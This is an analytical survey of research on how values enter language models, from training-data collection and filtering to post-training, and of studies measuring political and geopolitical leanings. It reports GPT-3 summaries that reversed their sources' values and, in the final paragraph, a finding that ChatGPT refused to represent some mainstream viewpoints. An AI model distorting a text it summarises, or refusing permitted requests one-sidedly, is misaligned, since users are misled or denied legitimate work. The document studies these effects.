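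Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalization in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent mentioned no societal need, and only two papers mentioned possible harms. The share of papers with ties to companies, through funding or employment, nearly doubled between the two periods, to 79 per cent.

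Pairs of annotators agreed on 87 per cent of their decisions about sentences, but their agreement about which values a paper contained was only moderate once the researchers allowed for chance. The ranking of the most common values is therefore more reliable than any single label. Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define these values in ways that concentrate power, for example in companies that can afford huge datasets. This is an interpretation of the papers that the percentages alone do not establish.

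Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, including abstracts from NLP. They used lists of indicative words to detect ten values, among them performance, fairness and usability. Mentions of seven of the ten became more common in the fields related to AI. Researchers may have come to care more about these values, or may just have learned to advertise their work more explicitly. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic methods and found that these favour values that are easy to spot.

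NLP researchers may be more concerned with society than the 2022 study suggests. According to *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (2025), papers on socially useful applications now make up nearly 20 per cent of those from the field's main research community, and an even higher share of NLP papers published elsewhere. But researchers who build a system to detect disease from medical notes, for example, can still judge it by average performance alone.

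### From the builder's values to the tool's

The studies of research papers categorised what people wrote about their work and never examined a product, so they do not show that language technologies embody values, though critics often draw that conclusion from such evidence. A researcher who values novelty can publish an excellent parser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences, and the parser will not favour novelty over anything else.

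The philosopher Zina Ward distinguishes four ways a judgement can involve values, as Elliott explains. Values can motivate a judgement, justify it or cause it, or the judgement can affect things people value. Suppose a builder sets a comment filter's threshold at 0.2 to please advertisers, justifies this by the need to protect children, and leans towards caution after years at a risk-averse company. Another builder might choose 0.2 out of sincere concern for children. The two filters would be identical and remove the same comments, so running them would not reveal that the first builder wanted to please advertisers.

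On the intention account, these two filters could still embody different values, like the identical copies in Klenk's objection. But that account does not support an argument from Rudner to the universal claim. A programmer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 out of habit has, in Rudner's sense, taken a position on how serious each kind of error is, but has not designed the filter for any value. On the intention account, the filter therefore need not embody one. On Klenk's affordance account, the threshold matters only if it changes what people can do. If nearly all of a filter's scores were close to 0 or 1, the choice of threshold would change almost nothing.

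The inference can also be wrong about which value a tool embodies. People who build tokenizers mostly want to encode text in few tokens. The result can be unfair to Amharic speakers, even though unfairness was never one of the builders' values.

The inference from how a tool was built to whether the tool itself carries values is strongest when a builder's judgement fixes a lasting feature that predictably favours some people over others. A tokenizer's vocabulary is one such feature, because it affects every text that anyone sends to the model. But the argument then depends mostly on the feature itself, since a critic can count the tokens without knowing anything about the builders' values.

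## Whether training data can be a neutral record of language

A tokenizer's vocabulary is its builders' own work, but other people wrote most of the text that a language model learns from. Defenders of neutrality can therefore compare the model to a mirror. They can argue that it learns to predict what people write, so any sexism in its output comes from that writing and not from its builders' values. Poibeau, in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, quotes a 2016 paper in which Bolukbasi and colleagues described this view and replied that builders should at least avoid making society's biases worse. The engineers, regulators and think tank members Poibeau interviewed considered bias an integral part of any corpus, and wanted to regulate applications rather than models.

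The comparison of training data to a neutral record is partly right. Nobody has to program a model to associate nurses with women, and a model without that association would probably misread many ordinary sentences. But the builders have added nothing only if the corpus represents how people use language, collecting and cleaning it doesn't make it less representative, and reproducing a pattern is different from endorsing it.

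### Whose writing gets collected

*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) compared the languages in the training data of GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020, with the languages people speak. English made up 93 per cent of the data, although it accounted for about 45 per cent of the web and was the first language of about 5 per cent of the world's people. Mandarin Chinese, the first language of 12 per cent, was not among the top five languages in the data. The web's own skew towards English explains only part of this imbalance, since the data OpenAI selected had about twice the web's share of English.

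Many people write nothing online. Around 2021, 97 per cent of people in Northern Europe used the internet, compared with 29 per cent in Africa, according to figures cited by Johnson and colleagues. Among those who are online, a minority writes most of what developers collect. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-2's developers gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In 2016, 71 per cent of Reddit's users were male and 59 per cent were under 30. In an open copy of that dataset, 1 per cent of the websites supplied 75 per cent of the documents. Women and rural people are underrepresented among the editors of Wikipedia, another common source. Of the ten people its English edition mentions most, only Queen Victoria is a woman, and seven are US presidents.

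Some of the text does not come from human writers. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, an English corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Google's patent website contributed more text than any other site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so translation programs had probably produced many of the English versions. About half of C4's pages came from computers in the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 0.03 per cent as many. Nigerians may publish on American servers, so these figures exaggerate the gap between American and Nigerian writers.

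Text that looks like a group's language may not have been written by its members. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, to read samples from C4. The readers judged that 51 per cent of the texts with features of the variety were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some seemed machine-generated, and others were companies' social media posts, including one that told customers to "ball out" by clicking a link.

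Somebody has to decide which people a language model should represent, and facts about how people write cannot determine that choice. This is true even if a defender of neutrality makes only the narrower, plausible claim that a corpus accurately represents the people who wrote it.

### What cleaning removes

Nobody would want to train a model on everything that Common Crawl collects. Much of the web is computer code, pornography or boilerplate such as privacy policies, and *What’s in the Box?* (2021) found hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl even after filtering. Developers therefore clean the text in several steps, in varying order. Dodge and colleagues published three versions of C4 that show how much disappears:

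| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every step except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

Language identification is an early step in filtering training data. A program estimates the probability that a page is in a given language, and C4 includes only pages that scored at least 0.99 for English. Such programs are unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the usual sequence of filters effectively removes both. A short story with dialogue in Scots is presumably more likely to be removed than a bank's press release.

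C4's filters also removed lines that did not end in a punctuation mark and pages with fewer than five sentences. These rules suit news articles better than poems or chat. The steps before the blocklist removed about 86 per cent of the tokens. Because Dodge and colleagues analysed only what the blocklist removed, much less is known about whose writing the earlier steps removed.

C4's blocklist removed any page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities, which includes "sex". The list's compilers had wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where a false alarm removes one suggestion rather than a whole page. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

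Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages the list removed by topic and found that only 31 per cent belonged to largely sexual groups, while others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In samples of 50 removed pages, 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the list was meant to catch, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

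The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the pages that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32 per cent of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6 per cent of those it labelled as white-aligned. The direction of this difference is plausible, but its size is doubtful. Deas and colleagues used the same classifier, which was trained on tweets, and had native speakers check the C4 pages it picked out. The speakers found features of African American Language in fewer than half of these pages, and in only 23 per cent of those the classifier was most confident about. Many of the pages without such features were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

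**Quality filters** are usually statistical. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the one that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a classifier that distinguishes ordinary web pages from a reference collection of Wikipedia articles, books and pages popular on Reddit. If $x$ lists the words and short phrases on a page, the page's score is

$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the reference texts score high. In effect, "quality" means resemblance to the reference collection.

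They ran this filter on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, articles from an entirely urban county scored about 7 percentage points higher than those from an entirely rural one, and a doubling of house prices was associated with a 1-point increase. All the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Subject mattered much more. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food. The scores were also a poor measure of quality in other senses. The filter scored unreliable news outlets as highly as reliable ones, and poems and plays by Pulitzer Prize winners below fan fiction.

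In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues used people's descriptions of themselves on their websites to study how filtering affects training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites their work as evidence that quality filters often exclude particular communities and topics.

More recent audits show that the problem persisted after GPT-3's filter. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove pages labelled as African American Language than those labelled as white mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, so a formal standard of quality does not always disadvantage a dialect. This test again relied on the doubtful classifier, so some of the removed text may have been spam. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters left most toxic text in place, so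 developers cannot justify them as a safety measure.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a Somali corpus whose filter scores a page by how many of its five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia. The corpus's makers report that the filter gives lower scores to news that contains many Somali names. A native speaker judged all 20 documents in a random sample of the finished corpus to be well-formed Somali, but that sample can't show what the filter wrongly removed because it includes only pages the filter kept.

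Even deduplication, the removal of repeated text, discards information from a corpus meant to record how people use language, because how often they repeat something is part of that record. After deduplication, a prayer that appears on a million pages counts once, the same as a paragraph that nobody ever copied. But if developers keep every copy, privacy policies will take up far too large a share of the corpus. Whether to count a text once or every time it is published depends on what the model is for.

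Good cleaning often makes a corpus a more accurate record of language, as a defender of neutrality could argue, since spam is not how people talk. But the makers of a corpus can only call it more accurate after deciding whose language it should match, and the audits suggest that they seldom check whether it does. The audits also cover only corpora and filters that outsiders can examine, so commercial developers may have fixed these problems or created worse ones.

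### When repeating is more than reporting

Someone who types up a racist speech does not endorse it, and the same seems true of a machine. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) use the example of a sentence attributed online to Aristotle, "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave." A speech recogniser should transcribe this sentence, and a translation system should translate it. But a chatbot should never answer with it when a user asks how obedient a wife ought to be, even if the sentence is common in its training data.

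Unlike a transcript, a chatbot's answer does not report what a particular person said. The user asked about wives, not word frequencies, so if the answer only shows what people tend to write, as a builder could insist, the program has answered a different question and the user has no way to tell. A model can also exaggerate a pattern, as when a translation system always writes "he" where people do so 60 per cent of the time. Deery and Bailey add that a widely used model exposes people to a bias they would not otherwise have met, and that what those people then write can end up in the next corpus.

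Summarising should be more like transcription, because a good summary gives only the author's view. In 2021 researchers tested GPT-3 on this task. The model had had little post-training at the time, so it was close to a plain predictor of web text. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. It replaces the 2022 paper on GPT-3's training data and uses the same experiments. According to *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson completely rewrote the paper and re-examined the raw data.

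The researchers, who between them were citizens or residents of ten countries, chose well-known texts from cultures they knew. They looked for texts with clear values, often ones that conflicted with majority opinion in the United States. They asked GPT-3 for either a short summary or one a second-grader could understand, usually six times for an English text and more for texts in other languages. They discussed as a group whether each summary had kept the original's values. Where they could, they compared the changes with national opinion in sources such as the World Values Survey, which covers views on religion, politics and family life in more than 120 countries.

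| Text | Summaries | Kept the original values |
|---|---|---|
| Australian gun law | 6 | 4 |
| Simone de Beauvoir on what men want from women | 9 | 3 |
| Angela Merkel on refugees, 2015 | 20 | 6 |
| French government on secularism | 12 | 1 |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | 8 | 7 |

The Australian law treats gun ownership as a privilege subject to public safety. One GPT-3 summary warned that the law would lead to confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense", and urged Australians to contact their representatives. De Beauvoir's passage mocks men who want a woman to resist them before she gives in. GPT-3 turned it into dating advice that women find nice men boring and are attracted to dangerous ones. Merkel had appealed to Germany's constitution and to sympathy for refugees, but one summary said she called for limits on immigration.

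Johnson and colleagues describe these changes as an American accent, but this is the least secure part of their interpretation. The warning about guns addresses Australian citizens, and GPT-3 could just as well have been imitating Australian opponents of the law. Similarly, many Germans wanted to limit immigration in 2015. GPT-3 also badly distorted a speech by Malcolm X, who was American. A fair test would have included equally difficult texts that agree with majority opinion in the United States, to see whether GPT-3 summarised those any better.

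The researchers also suggest that texts negotiated by many countries keep their values better when summarised, because the UN convention and a UNESCO document on AI kept theirs well. Their own examples make this doubtful. One summary of the convention declared abortion a human right, although the passage did not mention abortion. The UNESCO passage was about reducing AI's environmental damage, and one summary called AI "a powerful tool for tackling climate change". The two documents may have done well because official prose is easier to summarise than irony.

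The study has other limits. The researchers judged the summaries themselves, they did too few runs to get reliable rates, and OpenAI kept changing the model during the tests without documenting the changes. Nobody can repeat the experiment because the original model no longer exists. Later models summarise far better, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

They do count against the mirror argument, though. A summary that reverses its source reflects, at most, what other people have written on similar subjects, when the user asked for what this author wrote. A model trained on even a perfect record of general usage could therefore distort the text it summarizes.

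### Why removing bias does not make a model neutral

Deery and Bailey argue that even if the corpus is the problem, removing the offending associations also has moral drawbacks. They distinguish descriptive accuracy, which for a language model means capturing how people use words, from normative correctness, which means reflecting how people ought to use them.

Their main example is word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word by a list of numbers, or vector, so that words with similar uses lie close together. To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", a program looks for the word whose vector is nearest to

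$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}}$$

and finds "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the same procedure, starting from "computer programmer", could produce "homemaker". Such examples can overstate the bias. As Deery and Bailey acknowledge, many of these programs may not return any word from the question, so "programmer" was never a possible answer. Still, they think the success of these vectors and their sexism have the same source, since both come from learning how people actually write.

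Deery and Bailey call this a dilemma. If builders leave the associations in place, their products may spread and strengthen prejudice, but removing them may make the model work less well and takes away evidence of the prejudice. In 2018, for example, women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies, and Google changed its image search for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women. That may encourage girls to aim higher, but it also makes the disparity harder to see. Deery and Bailey doubt, however, that search results were an accurate record even before the change, since Google's ranking methods and skilled users both influence them.

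The dilemma arises only when a model does harm because it is accurate, so it does not justify C4's blocklist. Putting back harmless pages by Black or gay writers would make the corpus both more accurate and fairer. However, if people everywhere write as though nurses are women, more data would not remove that association, because even a corpus of everything ever written would contain it.

Deery and Bailey would rather correct a system's outputs than alter the underlying model, partly because debiasing methods often hide a bias without removing it. Researchers can then study prejudice in the uncorrected model while the public uses a corrected product. This makes the dilemma less severe than its name suggests, although someone still has to decide which outputs to correct.

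Poibeau argues that this decision can't be neutral, because calling something a bias requires a norm from which it departs, and norms differ between cultures. Europeans and Americans disagree about the limits of free expression, for instance, and people disagree about whether a link between gender and occupation is always a fault. Debiasing therefore reflects a point of view. That seems right, but it is not an argument against debiasing. A company that knows its chatbot recommends obedient wives takes a moral position whether it stops the recommendations or allows them, and stopping them is a good position to take.

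### Writers, curators and labellers

The people who wrote the text in a training set are one source of the values a model learns from it. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model built on C4. Each question named people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver. The model tended to choose Jewish people for favourable descriptions and Arab people for unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused the model's answers, but it is the most obvious explanation.

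Curators, who select and filter the text, determine how much of each attitude the training data contains. The sentiment gap between "Jewish" and "Arab" was 7.5 percentage points in C4 as a whole, 4.5 in its articles from The New York Times, and zero in those from Al Jazeera. A curator who used more of one news source and less of another would change the attitudes in the data.

Labellers mark examples as toxic or acceptable, and filters trained on their judgements shape the corpus. Gururangan and colleagues cite research finding that the results of Perspective, a popular tool for detecting hate speech, matched the attitudes of conservative white women among the annotators, who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic. Labellers also influence post-training. Johnson and colleagues note that when OpenAI tried to align an early model with human rights principles, 77 per cent of the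 raters were white and 74 per cent were US citizens.

Hiring labellers from the affected group helps, but they can still disagree. The three readers whom Deas and colleagues recruited agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text (0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement was 0.19 on whether a text was appropriate for a model to generate, and −0.02 on whether it was stereotyped. Someone who builds a filter from such labels has to choose whose judgement to use or average the labels, which may produce a view that none of the readers holds.

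Some of these values are clearly the builders' own. OpenAI's researchers thought that text resembling Wikipedia and published books was better for training, so they built a filter to select it. Nothing suggests that they also meant to favour writing by teenagers from expensive neighbourhoods. On the intention account, the filter could embody the preference for text like Wikipedia and books, but not the bias towards these teenagers' writing. On the affordance account, that bias could count against the filter if it affects what people can do with the resulting model, but it still would not be something OpenAI valued. The attitudes in a model may come from a Reddit user, a newspaper columnist and whoever compiled a list of rude words for a search engine. If all of these people count as the model's creators, then the values are the creators' own, but this is no longer a claim about the company.

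Responsibility does not depend on this. Van de Poel's view that designers must act once a harm has become systematic applies to corpora as well, and Dodge and colleagues advised developers in 2021 to stop using blocklists to filter web text. A developer who uses the same list today could easily find out what it removes, and could at least record the decision in a data statement. Keeping the list when that information is so easy to get means accepting the loss of those pages. The original curators came less close to choosing that loss, though accepting it is still not the same as wanting the pages removed.

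## Whether language models express their makers' values

Writers, curators and labellers all affect the attitudes a language model picks up, so a model could easily end up with values its maker does not share. Many people nevertheless assume that a chatbot speaks for the company behind it. The best-known evidence for this view is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), which compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026).

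### How 19 models described political figures

The models came from the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Buyl and colleagues took the names from a database of people with Wikipedia pages. They excluded anyone born before 1850, anyone who died before 1920, and anyone missing a Wikipedia summary in one or more of the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Politicians and activists needed less fame to be included than physicists or comedians.

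For each person, the researchers first gave a model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", without hinting at an interest in moral judgements. They then opened a new conversation with the same model, showed it the description as something "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive". They repeated this in whichever of the study's six languages the model supported. Only six of the 19 models supported all six languages.

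They also had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61, covering attitudes to subjects such as the European Union, the environment and free markets. A model's score for a tag is the average rating it gave the people with that tag. The pattern that best summarised the differences in scores ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. The next ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world and accounted for 11.3 per cent.

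Models from Western countries rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively highly, while models from Arab countries rated the same people relatively low. In a comparison of American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese, the people whom the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those whom the Chinese models preferred were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

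Models from the same country differed too. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people with progressive aims, while Grok was more favourable to those who supported national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen leaned more towards the United States and Europe, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan more towards China and Russia.

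### What the study can show about creators

The clearest result is that the same model can give different ratings in Chinese and in English. Who made the model can't explain this difference, because the maker is the same in both languages.

The regional averages are harder to interpret because they mix region with language. Three of the four Chinese models ran only in Chinese and English, so a third of the model-and-language combinations from China were in Chinese, compared with little more than a tenth of the Western ones. Buyl and colleagues varied both region and language when they compared American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese, because they wanted to show the combined effect. The Arab group consisted of just two fairly small models, so its distinctive ratings may reflect those models more than the region.

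Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok make a better comparison, because both companies are American and the researchers used English for both models. The gap between the models must come from some difference between the companies. But the companies also used different training data, which neither has fully disclosed, and Buyl and colleagues state that they did not try to identify causes.

Each model also rated its own descriptions. Two models could write almost the same paragraph about Snowden and get different scores if one of them rates a mention of surveillance reform as praise. The researchers accept that their scores reflect both how a model writes and how it rates. Having one model rate all the descriptions would have separated these effects, but that model's leanings would then have affected every score.

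A bigger gap is that nobody measured the creators' ideology. The study did not survey staff at Google or Baidu, so "creators" in its title refers to countries and to companies' reputations. Those reputations only partly predict the results. Few people would have guessed from them that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would be closer to Grok than to Gemini. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter because so many people use these models.

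The study gives good evidence that models differ in ways that often match where they come from. It gives much weaker evidence that those differences reflect the makers' own values, and none about how the values got into the models.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

Two companies' chatbots can differ because of pretraining, post-training or both. The developers of some downloadable models publish both the base model, which has only been pretrained, and a version that has also had post-training. The two share a pretraining corpus, a tokenizer and a maker, so if they answer the same question differently, post-training caused the difference.

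Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made this comparison for seven pairs of models from seven companies. They wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably, and in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' order and roles, and based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which most models' preferences reversed when the question did. Their score is

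$$\ln \frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}$$

averaged over opponents and scenarios. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The four Chinese companies' models scored as follows in English:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
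| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It also favoured an invented country called Zhaodong and disfavoured one called Bretherland, so the preference did not come only from remembered facts about China. Instructing Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the odds on the "more justified" question from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

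Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, and that in six of the seven pairs it moved in the direction associated with the maker. Qwen is strong evidence that this can happen, but the general claim is less certain. Seven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to one about one time in eight, although a test that also used the size of the shifts gave a more convincing result (p = 0.032). Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and for the three Western companies, the "maker's direction" only meant turning against China. Mistral, the one French model, scored −1.46 on favouring France in English and became mildly pro-French (+0.45) only in French.

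Base models are also hard to question, because they continue text and often don't answer. Before post-training, Mistral gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04 per cent in English, so its score is based on a tiny fraction of its output. The other base models mostly did choose an answer, but the researchers admit that these models might have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Post-training could then have exposed a preference instead of creating one.

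One pattern in their figures supports the argument that training data shapes a model's values. All seven base models, which no company had yet trained to behave like assistants, were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. The most likely source of the difference is the Chinese text they learned from, though the translations, which another language model produced, may have contributed.

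The study covers only fairly small models, and its scenarios leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. It also can't show whether a company wanted a pro-China model or got one as a side effect of training for something else.

### Preferences that survive post-training

The opposite experiment gives different base models the same post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with reward models, programs that learn from people's choices between answers and then score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model normally starts as a copy of a language model.

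The researchers asked ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". An earlier test compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences. For the greatest thing ever, the one based on Llama preferred variants of "Freedom" and the one based on Gemma preferred variants of "Love".

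Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the Llama and Gemma models themselves, including versions with no post-training. They then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed as training went on, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons between answers to remove most of it. For reward models built on Qwen, even that many did not close the gap. The gap was also still large in another team's models after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

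The mathematics of post-training helps to explain why the starting point matters. In a common method, training pushes the probability of an answer $y$ towards

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ determines how much the reward counts. Suppose a model initially answers "freedom" 6 per cent of the time and "love" 2 per cent. The reward must boost "love" more than three times as much as "freedom" before "love" becomes the likelier answer. Christian and colleagues add that the reward model has usually inherited leanings of its own, so pretraining can affect both factors on the right-hand side.

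The base models' influence also makes it harder to say who a chatbot's creator is. A small company that builds a chatbot on Llama may collect its own ratings and write its own principles, and still pass on a preference that began at Meta. Meta may not have wanted that preference either. Llama and Gemma differ in whether they favor freedom or love, but both come from large Californian companies, and it is hard to believe that this reflects a difference in the companies' official values.

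Political opinions can also appear before post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, whose developers publish its data and intermediate versions. They tested it on 239 policy statements, covering eight issues such as migration and welfare, from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, mostly to the left, but less consistently. Across three families of models, the positions in the training data correlated with those in the models' answers at an average of 0.88.

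That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation rests on eight issues and the four pretraining datasets resembled each other even more closely than they resembled the models. Answers that match one dataset would therefore match nearly any of them. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown causation. Still, the OLMo result is hard to reconcile with the claim that political leanings in general begin in post-training. Perhaps web text leans one way more consistently on welfare than on airspace disputes between countries.

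Better causal evidence for the role of pretraining comes from a case in which the slant clearly did not come from the model's maker. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. These articles matched 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in one open corpus, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia, according to the project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* Waight reports in an abstract of the work that after the team gave a downloadable model extra pretraining on these articles, its answers about China's leaders and political institutions became more positive.

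They also found that commercial models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom, though this is only a correlation. Their audits of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the team, has since reported that newer models complete phrases from state media at much higher rates. This shows that the models have memorised more of it, but not that it has more influence on the opinions they express. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search for state media in pretraining corpora to 114 languages. An American company could thus produce a chatbot that is more favourable to a foreign government in that government's language, without anyone at the company intending or knowing it.

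### Which part of post-training matters

The stages of post-training do not contribute equally to the values a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, saving copies throughout. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o judge how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

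Training on example answers changed the models' stances most, often very early. On immigration, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. The same model became 15 points more likely to be supportive after training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. Each shift matched the slant of the dataset. On the topics tested, 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

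People use both datasets mainly to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it views on immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote many of its answers. A developer who trains a model on WildChat may therefore reproduce the neutrality that OpenAI trained into an older model.

The next stage, training on choices between two answers, usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal, which seems a little too strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small effect to popular datasets in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in style and length and take similar positions.

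When the researchers made new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, the result depended on the training algorithm. With pairs that favoured supportive answers on immigration, DPO increased the small Llama model's support by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while the older PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. A developer might choose between these algorithms purely for cost or stability, but the choice partly determines whether the model's answers come to reflect the values in the ratings.

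The experiments suggest that a model's values come from several stages of training. Pretraining gives the model leanings, example answers can quickly override some of them, and ratings change them further if the answers raters choose between express different values. How much each stage matters depends on the value, the model and the data. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose makers do not publish the intermediate versions that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

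### How reliable the measurements are

Buyl and colleagues describe Alibaba's Qwen as the more internationally oriented of two Chinese models. In Bladon and Bent's tests, a smaller version of the same Qwen generation was by far the most pro-China of four models, especially against Japan, the United States and France. The two studies give very different impressions of Qwen, but they don't contradict each other, because Buyl and colleagues compared how Qwen and Baidu's model describe people, while Bladon and Bent had models judge disputes between countries.

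Many researchers have used political questionnaires, which force a model to choose from fixed answers. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that ordinary users seldom talk to a chatbot this way and that the questionnaires have their own biases. Bias in normal use is likely to be subtler, for example in which facts a summary includes. Open-ended answers are closer to normal use, but researchers then have to judge them, usually with another language model.

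When Bladon and Bent let the seven post-trained models give reasons before choosing, the preference kept its direction in six, but its size changed a lot. Gemma's score against China grew from −1.01 to −4.65, and Qwen's in favour of China shrank from +2.91 to +0.84. In its final answers, Qwen chose China only slightly more often than China's opponents.

Even punctuation can distort the results. Yi's first token was often an opening bracket, as in "(A)", so a program that looked only for a bare "A" or "B" missed most of its answers. This error made Yi appear to have moved towards China during post-training. When the researchers supplied the bracket themselves, they found it had moved away.

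Changes in wording are another problem, although researchers can average over them. Ceron and colleagues used six versions of each policy statement, including paraphrases, a negation and a reversal of meaning. They combined these with 12 sets of instructions and sampled every combination 30 times, giving 2,160 answers for each statement. A model that agrees with both free childcare and its opposite gets a score near zero, because it agrees regardless of content. Bladon and Bent found that rewording the question changed the size of a preference in Qwen and Mistral by up to about 30 per cent but never its direction.

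A model that avoids questions is harder to score. Suppose a chatbot declines 80 of 100 political questions and gives left-leaning answers to 15 of the other 20. It leans left 75 per cent of the time if only its answers are counted, and 15 per cent if every question is counted. Both figures are correct, and a reader needs both. Refusals can also be lopsided, which a score based only on completed answers would not show. Motoki et al. (2025) found that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to produce content representing some mainstream viewpoints, citing concerns about misinformation and bias.

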